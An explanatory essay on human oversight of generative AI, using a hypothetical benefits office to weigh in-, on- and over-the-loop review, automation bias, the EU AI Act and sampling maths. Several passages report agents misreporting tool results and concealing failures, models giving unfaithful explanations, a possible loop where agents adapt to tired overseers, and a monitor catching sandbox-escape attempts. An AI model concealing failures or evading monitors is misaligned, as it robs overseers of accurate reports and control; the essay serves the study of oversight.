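# Human oversight of generative AI without a person in every decision

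## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop, and what else could people do?

Generative AI produces open-ended content such as text, images or computer code, whereas most earlier machine-learning systems returned a single score or label, such as a credit rating. Companies and public bodies now use generative AI to write to customers, summarise medical notes and change working software, and some of what it produces is wrong. Human oversight is how people monitor an AI system, judge what it does, and stop or correct it. The best-known form keeps a "human in the loop", which means a person has to check each output or approve each action before it takes effect.

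Most organisations start by keeping a person in the loop. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described this as the current default, and many expected people to move from direct control to supervision as confidence in the systems grew. One participant, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to see how to "incrementally release the human". A defence project cannot make this shift, however good the technology becomes, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

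An imaginary public office pays benefits and uses a generative model to draft 2,000 letters a day to claimants. Some letters ask for a missing payslip; others announce that the office has granted a claim, refused it, or wants money back. The model works from the claimant's file, and a wrong amount, deadline or reason can leave somebody unable to pay their rent. The company that built the model is its developer, and the office that uses it is the deployer. To be safe, the office starts by having reviewers (people who check or approve single outputs) read every draft. At five minutes a letter, this takes about 167 hours a day, or the full working day of some 22 people. At one minute a letter, five people could read every draft, but a minute is barely enough to read the letter and leaves no time to check the file.

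### In, on and over the loop

With a human *in* the loop, no letter leaves the office until a reviewer approves it. With a human *on* the loop, letters go out automatically while an official monitors them and can hold one back or stop the whole run. With a human *over* the loop, senior staff set aims and limits (for example, no letter may threaten prosecution) and review overall results, such as complaints and successful appeals, without looking at single cases. If nobody does any of this, people are *off* the loop.

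The phrase "human in the loop" is much older than generative AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) distinguish three traditions behind it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the human in the loop is the pilot or operator who watches the automation and has to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises a consequential act. In 2012, Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a human must start the attack, can only abort it, or plays no part. In machine learning, the person supplies labels or feedback that developers use to train the model further. Someone who clicks "approve" for an AI system today may be doing all three at once, and may not know that the click is also feedback for training.

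People still use these terms differently. Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC), in its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), described "human-over-the-loop" as a supervisory role, which sounds closer to what most others call "on the loop". *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 paper on regulating mixed human-machine systems by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, counts anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in the loop", including people whom others would place "on the loop". They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because they want to describe what lawmakers do, and lawmakers often insert a person without making sure that the person can do the job. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, add "human in command" and regard all these positions as partial forms of oversight. They think much depends on whether the person can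 recognise a moment that calls for thought.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy from Baum and Laux, who draw a sharper distinction and hold that being in the loop differs in kind from being on it. A person in the loop is *constitutive*, meaning that the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is *corrective*, meaning that they stand outside the normal chain of causes but can prevent, modify or override the output. On this account, only the person on the loop is overseeing anything. The distinction has a practical consequence for the benefits office, because a reviewer whose click releases each letter is part of the process that produces the letters. If that reviewer stops paying attention, letters keep going out with a human approval attached, and nobody outside the process is watching.

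### Four questions for any design

Labels such as "human in the loop" don't specify what the person does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven things that person might do, including setting a goal, approving a plan, inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident. Each role gives the person different information and involves a different delay and workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan, for example, cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. It is therefore more useful to ask of any design what the overseer sees, when they see it, what they can change and whom they answer to.

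An overseer can catch only the mistakes they can detect from what they see. A reviewer who sees only the draft will notice a rude sentence but miss a wrong amount, because the right amount is in a file they haven't seen.

Baum and Laux divide oversight by timing into synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors operations in real time and can intervene at once. Asynchronous oversight happens afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, for instance, tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. In anticipatory oversight, people consider in advance what the system might do.

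The power to change things can range from editing a sentence to withdrawing the system. A reviewer who can only correct individual letters will keep seeing the same mistakes. Reviewers will also work differently under a manager who counts letters per hour than under one who counts successful appeals.

For the benefits office, the answers might look like this:

| | In the loop | On the loop | Over the loop |
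|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Each draft, ideally beside the file | The flow of letters, alerts, some single letters | Error rates, complaints, appeals |
| When | Before each letter goes out | While letters go out, or soon after | Before launch and at intervals |
| What they can change | That letter | A letter, or the whole run | The rules, the model, whether to use it at all |
| To whom they answer | A team leader | The manager of the service | The head of the office, and beyond that auditors and courts |

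An office can use more than one form of oversight. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats in-the-loop and on-the-loop control as complementary, and extends the loop to cover requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. Some writers also include society at large.

All this depends on which loop people mean, and they often disagree. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, where no human has been in the loop for moving the car since lift operators left, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. They see the same problem in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The article applies only to the last step, so it can miss earlier automated steps that may have largely determined the outcome. A reviewer at the benefits office who approves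 the wording of a refusal is in the loop for writing the letter, but may have had no part in the decision to refuse.

### What generative AI changes

Oversight of older systems was never easy, but it meant judging whether a single prediction or risk score was correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe how overseers of generative AI instead face long text or code that often has no single right answer to check against. They also have to catch hallucinations, meaning inaccurate or invented content that the system presents as fact, and cope with abilities that nobody programmed and that work unreliably. Two good letters to the same claimant may not share a sentence, so a reviewer can't check a letter against one correct version, and its worst fault may be something it leaves out.

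The volume of output also makes review difficult. A model can draft 2,000 letters in minutes and another 2,000 with little extra effort, but reviewers need a lot of time to read them.

Agents, which are generative AI systems that carry out many steps with software tools without a person directing each step, add a further difficulty. Suppose the benefits office lets its model look up records, recalculate an award, change the payment and post the letter. The letter doesn't show most of these actions, and it can be flawless even if the payment went to the wrong account. Mitchell and colleagues list what can go wrong: agents invent tools that do not exist, call real tools with the wrong settings, misreport what a tool returned, and sometimes give accounts of their own work that conceal a failure. An error in one step then carries over into the next. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in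 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, therefore insist on distinguishing between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action, and on controlling what an agent may do at the moment it acts.

The overseer's position also changes, because the person who approves an agent's steps is often its user, who wants the task finished. Testing before launch cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, because nobody can list them all in advance. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that agents have to be assessed while they run, and that people should be more deeply involved in assessing them. The first conclusion seems right, but the second needs a separate argument, since a person need not do the checking at run time.

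### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what the human is there to do, and that nobody can tell whether the human is helping unless they do. They identify nine possible roles, six of which are useful for judging a design: catching errors, giving reasons, treating people with respect, carrying responsibility, slowing the process, and being able to stop it.

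Catching errors is the obvious one, and it covers three tasks. The output may be plainly wrong. It may be right in general but wrong for this person, like a medical risk estimate that assumes the patient will accept blood transfusions when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. Or it may reproduce a bias in the data. A reviewer at the benefits office could catch the plain mistakes with the file open, and the cases that don't fit the general rule with some knowledge of the claimant. They would hardly ever catch bias, because it shows up across hundreds of letters, not in any single one.

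Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which was not generative AI, to detect fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud findings were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between the two figures doesn't cleanly measure what reviewers contributed, but a safeguard that leaves 44 percent of fraud findings wrong is a poor one. After a class action, the state agreed to extend that safeguard by involving a person in every finding of fraud.

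Giving reasons for a decision is a separate job from getting it right. A claimant who loses money wants to know why, partly to decide whether to appeal. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although the origin of the data mattered far more to them. Generative AI complicates the job of giving reasons because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any decision. That reason may not be what the decision was based on, so a reviewer who merely passes it on has not explained the decision.

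The argument from respect has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a machine's decision on a serious matter reduces a person to their data, so a human must decide even if the machine is more accurate. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "anachronistic". The weaker version is that a human should be involved so that the claimant gets a hearing and can add facts missing from the file. It is easier to design a process that meets this weaker requirement, and a reviewer who approves the machine's decisions without hearing the claimant does not meet it.

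Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold the person in the loop responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer who has only one minute per letter lacks at least the time, and may be there mainly to take the blame.

The last two jobs, slowing a process down and stopping it, do not depend on the human knowing better than the machine. Slowness sometimes helps. Crootof and colleagues mention requiring humans to approve individual trades as a way to curb high-frequency trading. At the benefits office, the delay from human review limits how many claimants a new fault can reach before somebody notices it. A pilot does the other job when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive, and stopping it takes a working override and a person who knows when to use it.

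The remaining roles that Crootof and colleagues describe are preserving jobs, linking the system to its users, and what they call the stand-in role, where the human's presence serves as proof that somebody has done something. They suspect that many humans in the loop now play the stand-in role.

One person doesn't have to do all six jobs, and some of them conflict. A queue that slows the process can also tempt reviewers to rush. Halting a faulty run requires someone on the loop with live information, while finding bias requires someone over the loop with the totals. Giving reasons and showing respect probably do require a person to read the individual file, but perhaps only for letters that hurt or claimants who object.

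### The conventional design in law

Many legislators have settled on some version of the human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues cite a count by the scholar Ben Green of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. The most influential text is probably Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer (the Act's word is "provider") must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

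- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

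The developer builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The deployer must supply the people. Under Article 26(2), as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it, they must have competence, training and authority. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) objects that nobody has spelled out who this person is, and that in many companies it is a former senior employee who was let go and then rehired as a contractor to supervise the software that replaced them. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested the draft article against the problems of public services, had already found little in it about the overseers' own responsibilities. The final wording is open to much the same criticism, because it lists what overseers must be able to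 do but gives them hardly any duties.

Article 14 also contains no general rule that a person must approve each output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and most of the listed powers would suit a person on the loop as well as a person in it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

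None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay it, and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules for many high-risk systems would have taken effect. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

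The benefits office may have longer to comply. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits. This would cover a model whose draft in effect settles the claim, but might not cover one that only words a decision an official has already made. If a covered system is in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the office and its supplier have until 2 August 2030.

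People may not be able to do what the article lists. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks set out what overseers must be able to do but contain little on whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point. Research on how often reviewers miss errors gives little reason to expect that a reviewer with 400 letters and a minute for each would catch the errors in them.

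## Why does checking every output so often fail?

Reviewers let errors through for four main reasons. They have too little time, they defer to the machine or tire of checking it, they lose the skill needed to check it, and some errors are not visible in the text they review. Hiring more reviewers would fix only the lack of time.

### Too little time

At the benefits office, five minutes was enough to read a letter. If finding the amount and the deadline in the claimant's file takes another minute, reviewing 2,000 letters a day takes 200 hours, or 25 people working eight hours each. With only two reviewers, the office would have 16 hours a day, or about 29 seconds per letter. If they spent six minutes on each letter, they would finish 160 a day and leave 1,840 in the queue.

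Corrections add to the reviewers' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. When these developers asked an agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Letters also need a full second reading if the model rewrites the whole text each time. If reviewers send back one letter in ten, the second reading takes another 20 hours a day.

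When reviewers fall behind, the model keeps producing outputs at the same rate, so either the queue grows or the checks get shorter. A manager can see a growing queue the same afternoon, but a wrong amount that a shorter check missed may surface months later in an appeal, or never.

### Deference and fatigue

Extra time does little for a reviewer who trusts the machine more than their own judgement. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Participants read beforehand that the AI had reached 96 percent accuracy in validation, but the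 researchers had set its advice by hand. It was right for 90 percent of the first ten sounds, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

With this advice, the physicians classified 81 percent of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58 percent in the last. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. If someone notices that an AI is wrong every time on a yes-or-no question, they can get the right answer by reversing its advice.

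Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people question bad advice by having them commit to an answer first. It didn't help. In the last block, this group scored 52 percent, while those who saw the advice first scored 65 percent. Their unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the sounds had not become harder. The physicians were giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led them to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

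The collapse was steeper than most real faults would be, and it came in the same order for everyone, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to an intermittent fault. A practising doctor would also have the patient in the room, which helps, but would be under time pressure from a full waiting room.

This AI sorted sounds into two classes and generated no text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of a language model, ChatGPT-4o, from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. About 70 percent chose to look at them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the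 physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because the score covers all six cases, the gap on the three faulty ones was probably greater than 14 points.

Those physicians used advice to make their own decisions, whereas a reviewer at the benefits office approves a finished draft. An experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Medical Economics reported in 2025, is closer to the reviewer's task. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 65 percent of the doctors, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

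Expertise helps people catch wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

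Fluent text probably makes people defer more, but the evidence is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong, but physicians did not follow this pattern. Deference can also change. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors, in which cues about the model's accuracy raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

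Fatigue is a separate problem that also often leads people to approve work without checking it properly. Agents repeatedly ask their users for permission to continue, and nearly all of these requests are harmless. Users who approve one after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One said they examined the output at first but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

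Laziness can only partly explain this. Several of the 12 checked important work more carefully than trivial work, and every good result is some evidence that the next will be good too. If one letter in 200 has a serious fault, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5 percent of the time. Their day also feels much the same whether or not they catch the ten bad letters in the pile.

### Loss of skill

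In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Mitchell and colleagues summarise the central irony as follows: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. An official who has written benefits letters for ten years may know that one kind of deduction usually goes with another, and will notice when the second is missing. A colleague hired last spring just to approve drafts has had little chance to learn this.

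Mitchell and colleagues apply this irony to AI agents, arguing more sharply that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has several steps, some much better supported by evidence than others.

An agent produces plans, reasoning and requests faster than its user can read them, so the user takes shortcuts. Direct evidence for this comes mostly from interviews. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. Several judged the finished code largely by the quality of the plan the agent had written beforehand, which is safe only if the agent followed that plan. These were experienced people at well-resourced firms who gave their agents fairly small tasks. Some checked much more strictly, and one read and approved every line.

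People then lose abilities they stop using, though the measurements come from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a multicentre observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which linked exposure to AI with a loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it concerns professionals doing their normal job, although an observational study cannot rule out other causes. Brain connectivity during essay writing is only distantly related to the ability to spot a wrong deduction. For programmers, the evidence is mainly self-reports. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated all the code.

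Mitchell and colleagues infer from this that people who oversee agents for a long time become worse at it. That is plausible, but they offer no study that follows the same overseers for months and counts the errors they catch. Their slogan also blurs the difference between careful review and mere approval. People probably lose a skill when they stop doing the task, and a reviewer who works through each letter with the file open is still doing a good part of it. The danger is greater for someone who merely approves letters, and people with 29 seconds a letter are unlikely to do much else.

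The most speculative step is a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by whether users approve of the result. A tired overseer approves quickly if the explanation reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, further training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential". They have evidence for parts of it, namely that people tend to prefer models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. It is still unknown whether agents adapt to their overseers' fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues propose an analysis to look for this.

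One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail, and the developers who break work into small pieces to check each one are already adapting.

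### Errors that do not show

Even an alert, skilled reviewer with plenty of time would miss some errors. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a "silent" defect that those checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Many did check the code, but their checks were too generic to reveal the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

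The benefits office faces silent defects all the time. A letter refusing a claim can have every date, sum and legal reference right but omit a hardship payment for which the claimant qualifies. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, observe that a text can mislead even when no single element is wrong. In their example, a model calls one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Either word may look reasonable to an officer who reads one report at a time.

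Asking the model to explain its output is a poor way to reveal such faults. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models gave coherent, step-by-step reasons that often did not reflect what had determined the answer.

People seem to rely on generative AI most where they are least able to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

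### Does review use up the time that AI saves?

Relins and Birks call human review of general-purpose AI "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that police forces want to give it. They argue that the work divides sensibly with an older, narrow tool. The tool supplies a score with a known error rate, and an officer adds context that the tool lacks and makes the decision. General-purpose AI takes over the officer's own analysis, for example by summarising a case file. An officer can find errors in the summary only by already knowing what it should say, in which case the summary is unnecessary, or by redoing the analysis from the file. Proper review therefore takes up the time that the AI would save.

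The time saved on each letter is the time it takes to write one by hand, minus the average time spent checking and correcting a draft. Suppose an official needs 15 minutes to write a letter, six to check a draft and, averaged over all drafts, one to correct it. The model then saves eight minutes a letter. At 2,000 letters a day, the work falls from 500 hours to about 233, even with every draft checked. Checking removes most of the saving only where it takes nearly as long as writing.

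Checking every output can use up the time that AI was meant to save. Hospitals have tried using language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds a message. Those two figures imply that the time per reply fell from nearly five minutes to almost four and a half. The researchers also warned that the effort of reviewing drafts might cancel out the gain. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), based on the records of 75 health professionals in New York, found that the professionals used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply, so it created reading that nobody had needed to do before. Across 35 studies of such drafts, *A scoping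 review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent savings in measured time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

Checking software can take far less work than writing it. A developer can write tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the right ones, and the computer then repeats them in seconds. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed asked agents to run agreed tests and report the results, because reading results is easier than reading code. Another thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Tests are a good answer to Relins and Birks because they let the developer recognise a failure without working out the solution.

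A test covers only what somebody thought to test. Relins and Birks cite work by Rein (2025), who gave models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had also passed their checks. The benefits office could automatically recalculate every sum and deadline at almost no cost per letter, so the reviewer would no longer have to check them. But finding out whether the letter leaves out something the claimant needed to know would still take a person with the file, or a much better automatic check.

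The charge of incoherence is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it fits summaries and assessments, where the worst fault may be an omission that a reviewer can find only by reading the source. It also overlooks partial review, since a quick reading that catches some errors can be worth the time as long as nobody claims it catches them all. But the office's budget conflicts with its promise to claimants that a person checks every letter, because with two reviewers it has counted nearly all of the 500 hours as savings.

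### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that a person and an AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Supporters of human review often assume that the combination will at least match the better of the two. It tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person and to gain when the person was better. It also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

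A reviewer can make a good system less accurate. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer overrules one answer in ten without knowing which are wrong. The reviewer will overturn nine right answers for every wrong one, and accuracy will drop to 82 percent. To improve on a good system, a reviewer has to know when it is wrong, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

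Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's language models, but later results look similar. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, also from 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with a language model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to the model helped so little even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

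*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with an AI that reads heart ultrasounds. Working alone, the AI identified all 100 cases of severe narrowing of the aortic valve. When five cardiologists used it, their rate of diagnosis did not improve, although they worked faster, agreed more often and referred patients for further tests more appropriately or more often. Some of the researchers work for Echo IQ, which has a commercial interest in such software, so the lack of improvement in diagnosis is more believable than the reported benefits.

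The heart-sound experiment is less comforting than the meta-analysis because physicians using the AI did worse throughout than the better of the two would have done alone. In the first block, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians using it were right 81 percent of the time. In the later blocks, the physicians did better than the failing AI, so they were correcting some of its errors, but they did worse than physicians working without it.

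Some evidence does support keeping a person involved, particularly for agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with a person in the loop than alone. Those people could steer the work as it happened and add preferences and knowledge that the agent lacked, rather than only approve or reject a result. A benefits official who has just spoken to the claimant can contribute in the same way, unlike one who sees only the finished draft.

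## Can people supervise by sampling and stepping in?

At six minutes for each letter and its file, the two reviewers at the benefits office can read 160 of the day's 2,000 letters. The office could instead let letters go out automatically and have the reviewers spend their 16 hours looking for problems, which would put them "on the loop".

### What a supervisor on the loop does

Suppose a software update makes the model treat monthly amounts as weekly ones while the office is sending about 250 letters an hour. An official with a screen of running totals, such as the average award and the share of refusals, will spot the fault if they happen to look. An automatic alert is more dependable because it notifies the official when a total leaves its usual range. The official then needs a working stop button and permission to press it without asking a manager first. If the alert comes after 20 minutes,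 about 83 letters have gone out. The office finds them in its records, writes to each claimant again and corrects the payments.

Another fault might not change the totals. If the model leaves the hardship payment out of a few refusals each day, the screen looks normal and no alert goes off. To find the fault, somebody has to compare a sample of the sent letters with the files. Samples are therefore most useful for faults that nobody thought to set an alert for.

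Some alert systems also stop the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that the company uses when testing its Claude models. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) checks for attempts to break out of the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who can work out what happened.

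Watching a screen for a rare fault is tiring in much the same way as approving letters that are nearly all fine, so an office would do better to rely on alerts and scheduled samples than on someone watching constantly.

### Slow enough to notice, reversible enough to repair

The number of people a fault reaches is the number of letters sent per day, times the share with the fault, times the days until somebody stops it. If an office sends 2,000 letters a day and 1 percent have the fault, it reaches 20 claimants a day. The office has 20 cases to repair if it stops the fault within a day, and 420 if it takes a month of 21 working days.

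Whether the office can repair an error also depends on how quickly it acts. An underpaid claimant can get the missing money a week later and be little worse off. After two months, the same claimant may have lost their flat, and back payment won't return it. Some harm can't be repaired even on the first day, for instance if a letter discloses a claimant's address to a violent former partner.

An office can give its staff more time to catch mistakes by delaying when letters and payments go out. If it prints letters during the day but posts them at six in the evening, an official who finds a fault at four can still hold back the whole batch. Sending payments the next morning gives similar protection. Claimants wait a few hours longer, which matters little for most letters.

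Complaints are a poor substitute for checking cases directly. In Michigan, some people never saw the fraud questionnaires, so their silence didn't show that the system was right. Similarly, a claimant who doesn't know about the hardship payment won't complain that it's missing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent) from the company's business customers and other developers. About 0.8 percent of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made the classification from limited context. The company's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. By that standard, every letter the benefits office posts is irreversible, even though the office could repair most of the mistakes in its letters.

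### How many letters to read

If a share *p* of all letters has an error, a letter drawn at random is free of error with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* letters drawn at random are all free of error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For the benefits office this gives:

| Letters read | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 | Error in 1 of 10,000 |
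|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 160 | 80% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, a reviewer has to read roughly 3/*p* letters, where *p* is the error rate and is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it in reverse. If *n* letters contain no error, one can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A sample of 300 letters with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1 in 100, which at this office means 20 wrong letters a day.

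The two reviewers need nearly two days to read 300 letters and almost 19 days to read 3,000, during which the office sends about 37,500. If one letter in 1,000 has the fault, 37 or 38 claimants will have received a faulty letter by the time the reviewers can expect to have seen one.

The formula applies as written only if the reviewer recognises every error they see. If they recognise only a share *d* of errors, *p* becomes *p* × *d*. A reviewer who catches one error in three, about the best the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment managed, needs three times as many letters, about 900 instead of 300 and 9,000 instead of 3,000. Sampling helps here because a reviewer with six minutes and the file should catch more errors than a reviewer with 29 seconds.

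The sample also has to be random. If reviewers always take the letters on top of Tuesday's pile, they will never see a fault that affects only Friday's letters. When reviewers find a bad letter, the office has to work out what went wrong and search its records for every letter with the same fault to find the others.

### Rare errors that do grave harm

Suppose one letter in 10,000 demands money that the claimant doesn't owe. The office then sends one such letter every five working days. A random sample needs about 30,000 letters for a 95 percent chance of including one, which takes 188 working days, or roughly nine months, at 160 letters a day. Random sampling picks letters regardless of the damage they could do, so it is no more likely to catch this demand than an equally common misspelt street name.

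Risk-weighted sampling takes more letters from the groups where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. Suppose 100 of the day's 2,000 letters refuse a claim or ask for money back. All the false demands fall in this group and make up one in 500 of its letters. The reviewers can read all 100 in ten hours. They now have a 95 percent chance of seeing a false demand within 15 working days, and if they read these letters before the evening post, they can stop it from going out.

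That leaves six hours for the other 1,900 letters, enough to read 60. If 1 percent of the 1,900 have an error, the chance of seeing one on a given day falls from 78 percent under the random sample to 45 percent. The office also has to weight the errors it finds. Each of the 60 stands for about 32 letters, while each of the 100 counts once, so one error in each group suggests about 33 faulty letters that day.

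The weighting works only as well as the office's judgment of which cases are risky. A new kind of fault may well appear in a group it considered safe, such as requests for a payslip, where a wrong deadline can end a claim. This is a good reason to keep some of the sample random.

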